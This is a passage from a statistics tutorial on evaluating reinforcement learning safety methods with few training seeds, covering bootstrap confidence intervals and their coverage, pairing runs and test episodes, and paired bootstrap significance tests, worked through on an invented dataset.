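The main measure in *SafeExplorer* is how often the robot falls before it first reaches a target reward, which makes failed runs harder to rank than when the measure is training steps. Hao could rank the failed runs last because they had all used the full number of steps. A failed run in *SafeExplorer* may have had very few falls, perhaps because the robot hardly moved. If total falls were used as the result for failed runs, a policy that never learned anything and never fell would look the safest. *SafeExplorer* therefore treats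 failed runs as censored. It reports how many seeds succeeded and the interquartile mean of falls over the successful ones.

Interpreting the result requires both the number of successful runs and the number of falls in those runs. On HalfCheetah, the three successful *SafeExplorer* runs had between 11 and 47 falls, while the five successful runs of an older method had between 80 and 698. *SafeExplorer* was clearly safer when it worked. It reached the target with fewer seeds, 3 out of 10 compared with 5 out of 10, but that difference is well within chance. With only three successes, the interquartile mean is the same as the ordinary mean, so it does not reduce the effect of an extreme run.

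The same problem can arise when researchers simply exclude a bad run. In the invented data, leaving out seed 5 has these effects:

| Runs included | Median, baseline → safety method (%) | Mean (%) | Worst run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 12 → 9 | 15 → 12.8 | 28 → 30 |
| Without seed 5 for either method | 11.5 → 8.5 | 11.75 → 8.5 | 15 → 10 |
| Without seed 5 for the safety method only | 12 → 8.5 | 15 → 8.5 | 28 → 10 |

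The median hardly changes, so it barely shows that anything is missing. But the safety method's worst run goes from slightly worse than the baseline's to much better. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* points out that scientists who test rats in mazes commonly exclude very poor performers, because they have identified genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks. Researchers who train policies rarely have a comparable reason to exclude runs. They can fairly repeat a run that stopped because of a power cut, but a run that finished and produced a bad policy is a result of the method.

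Hao kept such failures in an experiment with another learning algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic. Two of the 20 runs with the proximity penalty failed to learn to reach the goal. At the pillar size used in training, they lowered the average rate of reaching the goal without a collision to 85.5%, compared with 99.2% for the ablated version. Hao reports that the average would have been 94.6% without these two runs, but bases no claim on that figure. With a third algorithm, TD3, Hao retrained two failed runs of the new method with more frequent updates, but retrained none of the ablated version's runs. This selective retraining gives the new method an advantage, even though the paper discloses it.

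## Percentile bootstrap intervals and how far to trust them with few runs

The five paired differences in the invented dataset have a mean of −2.2 percentage points, and five new training seeds would give a different mean. Researchers could measure how much the mean varies by repeating the whole experiment many times, but this is almost never practical. The bootstrap, which the statistician Bradley Efron proposed in 1979, instead uses the observed runs as a stand-in for all the runs the method could produce and draws new datasets from them.

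### The percentile interval, step by step

1. Start with the n independent observations, here the differences −4, −2, −6, −1 and +2.
2. Draw n of them at random with replacement, so that the same difference can come up more than once. This gives one resample. Drawing without replacement would return the original five every time.
3. Compute the statistic of interest on the resample. The result is one replicate.
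4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, usually thousands.
5. Sort the replicates. Their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% percentile interval.

One resample might contain the differences from seeds 3, 1, 3, 5 and 2. These are −6, −4, −6, +2 and −2, so the replicate is their mean, −3.2.

With only five observations, a computer can go through every possible resample instead of drawing them at random. Each of the five places can hold any of the five differences, which makes 5⁵ = 3,125 equally likely ordered resamples. Since 2.5% of 3,125 is about 78, the interval runs from the 78th lowest mean to the 78th highest. Of the means, 76 are below −4.4 and another 50 equal it, so the lower end is −4.4. Another 61 are above +0.2 and 30 equal it, so the upper end is +0.2. The 95% percentile interval for the mean difference is therefore −4.4 to +0.2, which includes zero.

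### What more resamples can and cannot do

Most software draws resamples at random, which adds simulation noise. In this example, the 76 means below −4.4 make up 2.43% of the total, which is so close to 2.5% that about one in three analysts who drew 10,000 random resamples would report −4.6 as the lower end.

Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, calculates that about 15,000 resamples keep resampling noise small enough to give a 95% chance that an interval's lower end cuts off between 2.25% and 2.75% of the exact bootstrap distribution. He recommends 10,000 for routine use and more when a result is borderline, because two people who analyse the same data shouldn't get substantially different answers.

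Drawing more resamples brings the interval closer to what complete enumeration would give, but adds no information about the training method. If order doesn't matter, n runs have (2n − 1)! / (n! (n − 1)!) distinct resamples, which is 10 for three runs, 126 for five and 92,378 for ten. *How Much, Then Where* (2026), a study of language-model agents, draws 10,000 resamples from three training seeds, so each of the ten combinations of seeds comes up hundreds of times. It also resamples the test items within each seed, and it warns that the bootstrap distribution is discrete and the intervals are only approximate. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* draws 50,000 resamples, but from 50 seeds.

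No resample can contain a kind of run that the researchers never saw. Suppose a safety method lowers the violation rate by 2 to 4 points (3 on average) in 90% of runs and raises it by 20 points in the other 10%. Its true mean effect is −0.7 points. But 59% of experiments with five runs will include no bad run. In those experiments, every replicate will be between −4 and −2, so the interval will miss the true mean no matter how many resamples are drawn.

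An interval's coverage is how often it contains the true value over repeated experiments. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage, but in this example the coverage is at most 41%.

### The median of five runs, or of three

The same five steps work for the median. A resample of the invented differences has a median of −6 if at least three of its five values are −6. This happens in 10 × 16 + 5 × 4 + 1 = 181 of the 3,125 resamples, or 5.8%. Since that is more than 2.5%, the lower end of the interval is −6. The same count applies to the largest difference, +2, so the 95% percentile interval for the median difference runs from −6 to +2.

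The calculation used only the order of the differences, not their sizes. With five runs, the 95% percentile interval for a median always goes from the smallest observation to the largest.

This makes its true coverage easy to derive. If the differences come from a continuous distribution, each has a probability of 1/2 of falling below the true median. The interval misses the true median only if all five differences fall below it or all five fall above it. The coverage is therefore

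1 − 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 93.75%

which is close to the advertised 95%. With three runs, the smallest value is the median of 7 of the 27 ordered resamples, or 26%, so the interval again covers the full range of the data. But three runs all fall on the same side of the true median much more often than five do:

1 − 2 × (1/2)³ = 75%

A "95%" interval for a median from three runs is really a 75% interval.

Adding runs can lower the coverage. With seven runs, only 1% of resamples have the smallest value as their median, so the interval shrinks to run from the second-smallest to the second-largest observation. It misses the true median whenever at most one run falls on one side of it, so its coverage is 1 − 2 × (1 + 7)/2⁷ = 87.5%. With nine runs, the same two positions give 96.1%. For an odd number of runs, the ends can only be observed values, so the coverage changes in jumps. Hesterberg nevertheless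 considers the percentile interval for a median reasonable. The standard exact interval also ends on observed values, usually the same ones or their neighbours.

With three or five runs, the interval for the median difference excludes zero only if all the differences have the same sign. If a safety method had no effect and each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative, three differences would have the same sign by chance a quarter of the time. All three intervals in *How Much, Then Where* exclude zero, but they would probably have done so whenever the three differences clearly had the same sign. The paper sensibly gives more weight to its method coming out ahead in all nine combinations of seed and environment.

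### Why intervals for a mean are too narrow

The usual alternative for a mean is the t interval, which is exact when the observations follow a normal distribution. For the five invented differences, the t interval goes from −6.0 to +1.6 and is 7.5 points wide, compared with 4.6 points for the percentile interval.

Part of the gap arises because the bootstrap treats the five observed differences as the whole population. Their squared deviations from the mean add up to 36.8. Resampling uses a variance of 36.8/5 = 7.36, while the usual estimate, which corrects for estimating the mean from the same data, is 36.8/4 = 9.2. The bootstrap standard error is therefore too small, at √((n − 1)/n) times the usual one.

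The rest comes from uncertainty about the spread itself. Five runs that happen to agree make a method look more consistent than it is. The t interval allows for this by extending 2.78 standard errors to each side of the mean, whereas a percentile interval for roughly symmetric data extends only about 1.96. Multiplying the two factors gives the width of the percentile interval relative to the t interval:

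| Training runs | √((n − 1)/n) | 1.96 / t multiplier | Width relative to t interval | Approximate coverage, normal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 37% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 63% | 85% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 82% | 90% |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 91% | 93% |

A t interval would have 95% coverage in every row. This conflicts with the common belief, which Hesterberg calls backward, that the bootstrap is for small samples and classical formulas for large ones.

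With five runs, the interval for the median is wider than the one for the mean, but its actual coverage is much closer to the stated level. The two intervals estimate different quantities, however.

Tomilin and colleagues show that a small sample's spread can be misleading. They trained every baseline in their robot benchmark with 20 seeds on eight tasks and tracked the 95% confidence interval as they added seeds. On average, its half-width fell from about 90% of the mean score at two seeds to 40% at three and 22% at five. But on two tasks, Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower at three seeds than at 20. The first three runs happened to have similar scores, so a researcher who stopped there could not have known that more seeds would widen the interval.

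### BCa and other corrections

Many statistics packages offer a refinement of the percentile interval called BCa, for "bias-corrected and accelerated". It uses the same replicates but may replace the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles with others. The new percentiles come from this formula:

α′ = Φ(z₀ + (z₀ + z) / (1 − a(z₀ + z)))

Here z is −1.96 for the lower end and +1.96 for the upper, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The bias correction z₀ depends on the share of replicates below the original estimate, and is zero if that share is half. The acceleration a measures how skewed the observations are.

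If z₀ and a are both zero, the formula returns 2.5% and 97.5%, so for symmetric data the BCa interval is the same as the percentile interval and just as narrow. BCa corrects for bias and skewness but not for the two problems in the table.

In the invented data, a is only 0.011. Of the 3,125 replicate means, 1,482 are below −2.2 and 190 equal it. BCa gives −4.4 to +0.2, the same as before, if each tie counts as half, and −4.6 to 0.0 if ties don't count, as in the usual formula. With so few runs, whether an interval extends past zero can depend on how ties are counted.

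*Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (Owen, 2025) tested BCa on samples of 2 to 20 observations from seven distributions, with 10,000 simulated datasets of each size. BCa's coverage was too low for all seven. With ten observations from an exponential distribution, which is right-skewed as violation rates often are, BCa intervals covered the mean 87.7% of the time and t intervals 90.0%. *Quantifying Uncertainty* (2024), which reviews earlier simulations, reports that studies often recommend BCa for statistics other than the mean, but that some found it performs badly in small samples.

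Theory supports the same warning. Owen lists large-sample formulas for each method's coverage error. Unlike the formula for the t interval, those for the percentile and BCa intervals both contain the same negative constant, which lowers coverage even for normal data.

Hesterberg suggests a more direct fix, the expanded percentile interval. It moves the percentiles outward until the interval would match the t interval for normal data. With five runs, it uses the 0.1st and 99.9th percentiles, which gives −5.6 to +1.4 for the invented differences. Hesterberg finds that this greatly improves coverage in small samples, though coverage is still poor with five observations.

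With three runs, neither correction can widen the interval. One resample in 27 consists of the smallest value three times, and one in 27 of the largest. Both shares are more than 2.5%, so the ordinary percentile interval for the mean already covers the whole range of the data. No method that picks percentiles of the replicate means can go outside that range.

The bootstrap t interval can go further. It divides each replicate's distance from the original mean by the resample's own standard error, and uses the percentiles of these ratios in place of the t multipliers. In Owen's exponential example its coverage was 94.2%, but its average length was 1.87, against 1.33 for the t interval. With three distinct observations the 95% interval is infinitely long, because a resample made of one repeated value has a standard error of zero. Owen proposes a version that keeps the interval finite by giving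 every observation a random positive weight. In the same example, its coverage was 93.1% and its average length was 1.52.

For the mean of five paired differences, the ordinary t interval is a sensible default unless the data are strongly skewed. Owen cites a 2023 comparison by L'Ecuyer and colleagues on 2,400 numerical integration tasks. A method failed a task if its 95% intervals contained the true value fewer than 927 times out of 1,000. The percentile bootstrap failed 1,698 tasks, the bootstrap t failed 81 and the t interval failed 3. The estimates in those tasks were nearly symmetric, which favours the t interval.

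### Coverage studies in reinforcement learning

Two influential studies tested bootstrap intervals on real training runs and seem to disagree about how many runs are enough. The earlier one, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), argued that researchers could use percentile intervals with their typical 3 to 10 runs, as long as they combined results from many tasks.

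Agarwal and colleagues trained one algorithm 200 times on each of 26 Atari games. They drew 10,000 small sets of runs from the 200 and checked how often a 95% interval contained the value computed from all 200. Their stratified bootstrap resampled runs separately within each game, then computed one score across all the games. With three runs per game the intervals were too narrow, but by ten runs the percentile intervals had good coverage. BCa did worse than the simpler percentile method when runs were few.

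The factors in the table help explain this pattern. With 26 games, the random errors partly cancel and there is much more information about the overall spread, so the missing t correction matters little. But the factor √((n − 1)/n) depends on the number of runs per game, not the number of games. If the combined score were roughly normal, this factor alone would reduce coverage to about 89% with three runs per game and 94% with ten. Hesterberg encountered an extreme case in a British survey of welfare fraud, which had only two people in each stratum, so the bootstrap standard error would have been about 30% too small.

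Agarwal and colleagues also checked intervals for the mean score on each game separately. These needed at least 20 to 30 runs to come close to 95% coverage, and for many games coverage was still too low at 30. The per-game results are more relevant to a paper that compares two methods on a single robot task, because it can't average over tasks as the 26-game results do.

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They compared eight algorithms on 14 simple environments, including Mountain Car and small grid worlds. To approximate the truth, they ran each algorithm about 334,000 times in each environment. They drew 1,000 datasets for each of several sample sizes, from 10 to 1,000 seeds, and computed percentile intervals from 10,000 resamples of each dataset. When every environment had equal weight, the intervals became reliable only at about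 100 seeds per algorithm and environment according to the main text, although a figure caption gives 50.

Agarwal and colleagues checked whether one interval contained one true value. Jordan and colleagues wanted to rank all eight algorithms, so they counted a failure if any of the eight intervals missed. They therefore divided the permitted 5% error by 112, the number of algorithms times the number of environments, which meant that each end of an interval had to cut off only about two in 10,000 replicates. Percentiles that extreme depend heavily on the most unusual runs, which a small sample is likely to lack.

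They also scaled the scores differently. The Atari scores used fixed reference points, the performance of a random player and an average human. Jordan and colleagues divided each algorithm's performance by that of the other algorithms, which they had to estimate from the same limited data, so errors in the denominator add to the uncertainty.

Coverage can't be the only criterion, as an alternative weighting in the same study shows. The weights of the environments and reference algorithms were chosen adversarially, so that no algorithm could come first merely because the weights favoured it. The intervals were then valid with far fewer seeds, but only because they were very wide, and they could rarely be used to distinguish the algorithms.

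In both studies, percentile intervals from the smallest samples could be too narrow. Neither study included a paired comparison of two safety methods on one robot task, so 10 and 100 runs are not general thresholds.

### Violation rates close to zero

In more recent simulations, Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, tested intervals for proportions with samples of 10 to 250 and true values from 0.5 to 0.95. The percentile bootstrap was among the least accurate methods, with coverage sometimes far below 95%. It is especially erratic when the sample is small and the proportion is near 0 or 1, so this problem matters most for the safest policies.

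The extreme case is a policy with no violations. One of the quadrotor policies trained by Yun and colleagues stayed under the ceiling in all 1,000 test episodes. Every resample of those episodes also contains no violations, so the percentile interval for the violation rate goes from 0% to 0%, as if 1,000 tests had established the rate with certainty. Anglin recommends the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, which gives 0 to 0.38% here. Anglin also proposes adding equal numbers of invented successes and failures to the data before resampling. With one of each, this policy's interval would be about 0 to 0.3%.

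The same thing happens when researchers count training runs. If none of five policies exceeds a violation limit, the bootstrap interval for the share of bad runs is again 0% to 0%, but the Wilson interval is 0% to 43%. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* avoids this problem by using the bootstrap only for mean returns and Wilson intervals for the probability that a new training seed will learn to reach the second phase of a task. When none of its 50 seeds did so, the Wilson interval was 0% to 7.1%.

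## Pairing runs and test episodes

The t interval for the mean difference, −6.0 to +1.6 points, depends on how the runs are paired by training seed. If the two runs in each row of the table share only a label, the pairing is arbitrary, and the safety method's results could just as well be listed in a different order.

Pairing means comparing results that share a source of variation, so that the shared part cancels in the difference. Researchers can pair test episodes by starting both policies from the same positions, so that neither gets an easier test. They can also pair training runs by giving both methods the same training seed, in the hope that a lucky or unlucky start affects both the same way. Simulation researchers call this reuse of random numbers the method of common random numbers.

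### The covariance formula

Let X be the safety method's violation rate with some training seed and Y the baseline's rate with the same seed. Write x and y for their distances from the methods' true means. Then (x − y)² = x² + y² − 2xy, and averaging over all possible seeds gives

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(X, Y)

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), is the average of xy, where x and y are the deviations of X and Y from their means. It is positive if seeds that turn out badly for one method tend to turn out badly for the other, and zero if the runs are unrelated. The variance of the mean of n paired differences is the variance of a single difference divided by n.

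In the invented data, the variances are 93.7 squared percentage points for the safety method and 57.5 for the baseline, and the covariance is 71.0. The variance of a paired difference is therefore 93.7 + 57.5 − 2 × 71.0 = 9.2, and the standard error of the mean difference is √(9.2/5) = 1.36 points. An unpaired analysis leaves out the covariance and gives √(151.2/5) = 5.50 points. Both analyses estimate the same difference, −2.2 points, but the unpaired t interval runs from about −15 to +10 points.

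The correlation between the two methods' results, which is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, is 0.97. By this measure, the training seed almost completely determines how the results rise and fall together.

### One bad seed

Most of that correlation comes from seed 5, which went badly for both methods. Seed 5 contributes 79% of the sum used to calculate the covariance. The table shows the effect of removing seed 5, and of swapping the labels on the safety method's runs with seeds 4 and 5.

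| Data | Correlation | Unpaired standard error (points) | Paired standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five seeds | 0.97 | 5.50 | 1.36 |
| Without seed 5 | 0.46 | 1.41 | 1.11 |
| Safety method's labels 4 and 5 swapped | −0.19 | 5.50 | 5.99 |

Swapping the labels changes no policy and no violation rate, but it more than quadruples the paired standard error.

Even if the seed did not link the runs, the worst run of each method would have the same seed one time in five by chance. With these ten violation rates, any such match gives a correlation of at least 0.92, however the other runs are paired. A correlation of 0.97 from five pairs is therefore weak evidence that the seed links the runs.

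A shared seed could also be the real cause. Both methods might start from the same poor initial weights, or meet the same difficult layouts early in training and learn the same bad habit. To test the initial weights, researchers could keep those from seed 5, change all the other random numbers, and train both methods several more times. If both kept producing bad policies, the weights would be the likely cause. Without such an experiment, researchers can justify pairing only by how the training programs use the seed.

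### When a shared seed links two training runs

Paired results are most closely linked when they come from the same trained network. If the safety method is a runtime filter, researchers can test each policy with the filter on and off, as Yun and colleagues did with one of their policies. If it is a fine-tuning method, researchers can create a similar link by training five base policies and fine-tuning each one with both methods.

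Two separate training runs are harder to pair, even with the same seed. The seed fixes the sequence of random numbers, but the program takes the next number whenever it needs one. Suppose the safety method has an extra network that predicts violations. If the program draws that network's initial weights first, it takes numbers that the baseline uses for something else. Every later draw then shifts, so the two runs may have different initial policy weights and different environment layouts.

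Researchers can prevent this by using separate random number generators for the initial weights, the data order and the environment. *TANDEM* (2026), which trains teams of agents by reinforcement learning, calculates the seed of each training world from the episode number alone, so all the methods it compares train in the same roughly 12,000 worlds. However, it trains each method only once, so its statistical test compares particular policies over 100 matched test episodes.

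In reinforcement learning, the runs soon diverge even with identical random numbers. The two networks differ after the first update, so they choose different actions and learn from different situations. A shared layout can still make an episode hard for both policies. In imitation learning, the demonstrations do not depend on the policy, so a shared seed can keep the data in the same order throughout training.

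Some programs don't control their random numbers. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026), an audit of a cyber-defence benchmark, describes a training program that never seeds the generators used to choose actions. Two runs with identical settings diverge from their first updates, so even one method's results do not repeat. *GzDRL* (2026), by contrast, is a robot simulator built for reproducibility. When its developers trained one method five times with the same seed, the learning curves coincided, while different seeds gave widely different curves. That repeatability is useful for pairing, but it does not show that a second method's run with the same seed would turn out similarly.

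A simple check is to switch off whatever distinguishes the new method and see whether it reproduces the baseline's run. Wong (2026), in *Empirical Reset Pose Curriculum for Multi-Step Manipulation Task*, tested a training method that restarts some practice episodes just before the step where a robot arm is struggling. He checked that his seeds were deterministic against an unmodified program and against his own program with these restarts switched off. This check can catch accidental shifts in the random numbers, but it cannot measure how much correlation remains between paired runs once the method is on. In Wong's main experiments, about 30% of resets used the new starting points.

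### What shared seeds have gained in practice

The best evidence for pairing seeds comes from economics. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, trained two versions of a simulated government to set taxes for 100 households. One version could also pay a universal basic income. Sharma trained both with the same 22 seeds for each of three objectives. Across seeds, the two versions' results correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 for economic output and 0.68 to 0.96 for wealth inequality.

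When the government's objective combined output and equality, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a standard measure of inequality, by 0.039, with a paired 95% interval of −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same runs as independent gave an interval of −0.097 to +0.018, so only the paired interval excluded zero. For output per person, pairing made the interval about ten times narrower.

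Sharma suggests that training settles into one of a few tax regimes, that the seed largely determines which one, and that adding a basic income only adjusts it. In support, he found that under the combined objective, the typical difference in output between versions with and without a basic income, trained from the same seed, was only about 6% of the variation between seeds. The two versions used the same algorithm and settings and differed by one extra policy instrument. Pairing might fail for a safety method that changes the reward or restricts exploration, because the method could send training into a different regime and the seed's influence might then disappear.

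Sharma also expresses the gain as an effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would give the same precision. His formula multiplies the number of runs by (Var(X) + Var(Y)) / Var(X − Y). In the invented data, ten paired runs have an effective sample size of 164, largely because two bad runs share a label.

*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* pairs all five methods by seed number, even though they don't all derive their environment's randomness in the same way. Each of the 50 training seeds puts every method's random number generator in the same starting state. The three methods that store their estimates in a table then derive their environment's randomness in the same way, but the two that use neural networks first split off a separate stream for their initial weights.

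Its published intervals allow a rough estimate of how much pairing helped. In a simulated gene-therapy task, the new table-based method had an average return of 83.6, and a version that knew the task's hidden rule from the start had 83.7. Each average had a 95% interval of about ±0.15. If the runs were unrelated, the interval for the difference would be about ±0.2, and the paired interval, from −0.3 to +0.1, has the same width. On a traffic-signal task, the interval would be about ±0.4 for unrelated runs, and it is about ±0.3 with pairing. The figures are rounded too coarsely to calculate the correlations, but these must be far below Sharma's highest values, even though the methods used the same random draws for the environment.

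*Same Label, Different Interface* instead resamples the ten policies in each condition independently, because its conditions shared only seed labels. For tightening a nut with and without a smoothing filter, the medians differ by 0.199 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an interval from −0.309 to +0.477. Pairing the policies by seed number might have made that interval narrower or wider, but any change would have depended only on which policies happened to share a number.

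### Pairing test episodes

The covariance formula also applies to individual episodes. If a violation counts as 1 and a safe episode as 0, the variance of one paired difference is d − D², where d is the share of matched episodes in which exactly one of the two policies violates the constraint, and D is the difference between their violation rates.

The two seed-1 policies have violation rates of 12% and 8%. If their violations are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is 1.3 points. It is smallest when the baseline policy also fails in every episode where the safety method's policy fails. In that case, d is 4% and the standard error is 0.6 points.

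Matching episodes helps less when we compare the methods themselves. Across the five invented seeds, removing all testing noise would lower the standard error of the mean difference only from 1.36 to about 1.18 points, because most of the variation comes from training.

*Task Convergent Flow Matching for Generative Robotics* tests ways of improving a trained policy's planned movements before the robot carries them out, and it matches episodes unusually thoroughly. In each episode, every version gets the same starting state, the same random seeds for the simulator and the policy, and the same initial noise for generating the policy's first movement. When the bootstrap draws an episode, it takes both versions' results from that episode.

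Even this careful matching doesn't guarantee a more precise comparison. In one study, two search methods succeeded in 86.5% and 79% of 200 matched episodes in which the robot pushed a T-shaped block. An unpaired interval for the 7.5-point gap would run from about 0.1 to 14.9 points, but the study's paired interval includes zero. The shared starts seem to have reduced the variance very little. Pushing a block involves many small contacts, and two searches can soon move it differently from the same start.

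On physical robots, nobody can repeat a starting state exactly. To get close, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, recommend overlaying a saved image on the live camera view and moving the objects until the two line up. They also recommend blind A/B testing, which alternates between the policies in one session without telling the evaluator which is running. Alternating spreads changes in lighting or wear over both policies, and blinding keeps the evaluator's expectations from influencing the scores.

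The researchers tested two shirt-folding policies from five starting arrangements, five times each. The policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of their tests. Both always succeeded from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. If one policy had been tested mainly on the easy arrangements and the other mainly on the hard ones, the first would have looked much better just because of the arrangements.

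In another experiment, two policies had to put an energy bar on a tray. Each policy had two attempts from each of ten arrangements, and they succeeded in 13 and 14 of their 20 attempts. The correlation between the policies across arrangements, calculated from the reported failures, is only about 0.25. Pairing by arrangement lowers the standard error of the difference from about 20 to 17 percentage points. The gain is small because the policies failed in different ways. When one policy failed, it usually hadn't grasped the bar or had dropped it. The other always picked up the bar, but sometimes put it in the wrong place or moved away from the tray.

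### What breaks a match

A simulator can make it easy to test policies from the same starting states. *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (2026), a benchmark of robot memory, fixes the first evaluation seed and runs 50 episodes per task, so a given episode number has the same starting state in every laboratory. Other simulators accept a seed but use it for only some of their random choices, and some, like Bullet Safety-Gym, do not reproduce starting states from it at all.

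In *Faster and Better?*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited seven benchmarks for robot policies and found several faults of this kind. In RoboTwin, the same seed can give the robot different instructions in different runs, and the positions of background objects can depend on how many episodes the program has already run. VLABench does not pass the requested seed to its scene generator. In RoboCasa, even restoring a saved state can fail, because the robot and objects return to their saved positions but the program judges success by target positions from another scene.

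Researchers should record and compare the starting states, instructions and success criteria of matched episodes, as well as their seeds. Starting a new copy of the simulator for every episode, as *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* does in its driving tests, prevents earlier episodes from affecting later ones.

Episodes can also diverge after starting identically. *TRACE* (2026) trains robots to follow a moving target. Its graphics processors do not repeat calculations exactly, so the same policy sends slightly different commands each time it is tested, and the episodes diverge. When *TRACE* re-evaluated the system in September with newer code, only 74.6% of the episodes had the same outcome as in April.

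Random mismatches like these reduce the covariance but favour neither policy. A systematic mismatch is worse because it biases the comparison. After reorganising their laboratory, Kress-Gazit and colleagues retested one of the shirt-folding policies from four of the same arrangements. The policy failed all eight attempts, although it had previously succeeded in 13 of 20. If they had tested one policy before the reorganisation and the other after it, they could have mistaken the effect of the room for a difference between the policies. Objects that gradually shift between trials cause the same problem if one policy is always tested second.

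### The cost of useless pairing

If the paired runs are unrelated, pairing doesn't reduce the variance of the estimated difference, and it leaves less information for estimating that variance. With five runs per method, a paired t interval estimates the variance from five differences and extends 2.78 standard errors to each side. If both methods have the same variance, an unpaired interval can use all ten results and extends 2.31 standard errors. For normal data with no correlation, the paired interval is about 17% wider on average. Pairing gives a narrower interval on average once the correlation exceeds about 0.5 with three runs per method, 0.3 with five and 0.1 with ten.

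Sharma writes that pairing loses no efficiency when the correlation is zero. This is true of the estimate's variance, but pairing still widens the interval. The increase would be only about 2% with his 22 seeds, but it matters with three or five. If the correlation is negative, pairing also increases the standard error, as in the example with swapped labels.

Pairing also leaves fewer rearrangements for an exact test, which compares the observed result with the results from every rearrangement of the data that chance could have produced. Five pairs allow 2⁵ = 32 rearrangements, because each difference can only keep or change its sign. Ten unpaired runs can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways. The seven seed pairs in *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (2026) allow 128 rearrangements, compared with 3,432 if the same 14 runs were treated as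 unpaired.

Researchers should decide whether to pair runs before they see the results, based on what the two runs share. A paired t interval for unrelated runs is still valid, but wider than necessary on average. If researchers calculate both the paired and unpaired standard errors and report the smaller one, they will tend to choose pairing whenever bad runs happen to be paired with each other, and their intervals will be too narrow.

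## The paired bootstrap significance test and its exact alternatives

After pairing their runs, researchers often use a significance test to decide whether the safety method's advantage could be due to chance. The five paired differences in the invented dataset are −4, −2, −6, −1 and +2 percentage points. A common form of the paired bootstrap test gives a p-value of 0.045, just below the usual threshold for significance, while an exact test gives 0.125.

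### The null hypothesis and the p-value

The test measures evidence against the null hypothesis, which here is that the safety method makes no difference to the violation rate. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. A one-sided p-value counts only mean differences of −2.2 or lower, which favour the safety method at least as strongly as the observed result. A two-sided p-value also counts differences of 2.2 or higher.

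Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. A valid test gives a p-value this low in at most 5% of experiments where the null hypothesis is true.

The chance that a significant result is wrong depends partly on how many of the tested methods work, so a p-value of 0.04 does not mean there is a 4% chance the method is useless. Suppose a laboratory tries 1,000 methods, of which 100 work, and its test detects 50 of those. At a 5% significance threshold, it also gets about 45 false positives from the 900 that don't work, so nearly half of its 95 significant results are wrong.

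### Two versions of the bootstrap test

The common version of the test uses the same replicates as the percentile interval, here the means of resampled paired differences. It computes the fraction of replicates on the wrong side of zero.

In the invented data, 141 of the 3,125 possible resamples have a mean of zero or more, which gives 141/3,125 = 0.045. Fifty of those resamples have a mean of exactly zero, so a program that counts only means above zero would report 0.029.

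This count contains the same information as the percentile interval, which excludes zero only if less than 2.5% of the replicates are on the wrong side of zero. But it isn't a p-value, which depends on how the mean would vary if the method's true effect were zero. The replicates are centred on −2.2, so they show how the mean might vary if the true effect were −2.2. Graham, Mathur and Baldwin (2014), in *Randomized Significance Tests in Machine Translation*, point out that the common version of the test "makes no attempt to simulate the null hypothesis distribution".

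The second version simulates the null hypothesis by first subtracting the observed mean, −2.2, from every difference. The shifted differences are −1.8, +0.2, −3.8, +1.2 and +4.2, which average zero but have the same spread as the originals. The test then resamples these values. Of the 3,125 possible resamples, 126 have means of −2.2 or lower, so the one-sided p-value is 0.040. Another 141 have means of +2.2 or higher, so the two-sided p-value is 267/3,125 = 0.085.

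Programs can skip the shift and count the original replicates that are at least twice as large as the observed difference, here −4.4 or lower. The textbook chapter *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* teaches the test in this form and explains that the resamples come from data that already favour one system, so a replicate is surprising only if it is at least double the observed difference.

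The two versions give the same answer when the replicates are symmetric around the observed difference (2013 reading notes from ÚFAL, a computational linguistics institute in Prague). The invented replicates are slightly lopsided, which explains the gap between 141 and 126. Shifting the distribution corrects its centre, but its spread still comes from five observed differences. The second version is therefore too optimistic for the same reasons that percentile intervals for a mean are too narrow.

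### From sentences to training runs

The test became popular in machine translation. In *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*, Koehn (2004) used it to compare systems by their BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation's words and phrases match a human translation. The standard formulas did not apply because a BLEU score is not an average over sentences. Koehn had two systems translate the same 300 sentences, drew about 1,000 resamples of those sentences, and concluded that one system was better if it scored higher on at least 95% of the resamples.

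To check the method, Koehn divided 30,000 sentences into 100 test sets of 300. In the hardest comparison, the two systems' scores on all 30,000 sentences differed by only half a BLEU point. Twelve test sets led to the right conclusion, one to the wrong one and 87 to none. Test sets of 100 sentences produced more false conclusions, and Koehn suggested that 100 sentences might be too few. But the systems in all nine of Koehn's comparisons really differed, so the experiment could not measure how often the test finds a difference between equally good systems.

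The doubled-difference rule comes from Berg-Kirkpatrick, Burkett and Klein's *An Empirical Investigation of Statistical Significance in NLP* (2012). Their test sets included 48 collections of documents for summarization and 2,034 sentences for German-to-English translation. In one experiment, they treated the 24,000 sentences of the Brown corpus, a collection of English texts, as the whole population and drew test sets of 1,600 sentences from it. When the p-value was between 0.04 and 0.06, the system that did better on the test set also did better on the whole corpus 92% of the time. When the test sentences came from the Wall Street Journal instead, a p-value in that range did not help predict which system would do better on the Brown corpus.

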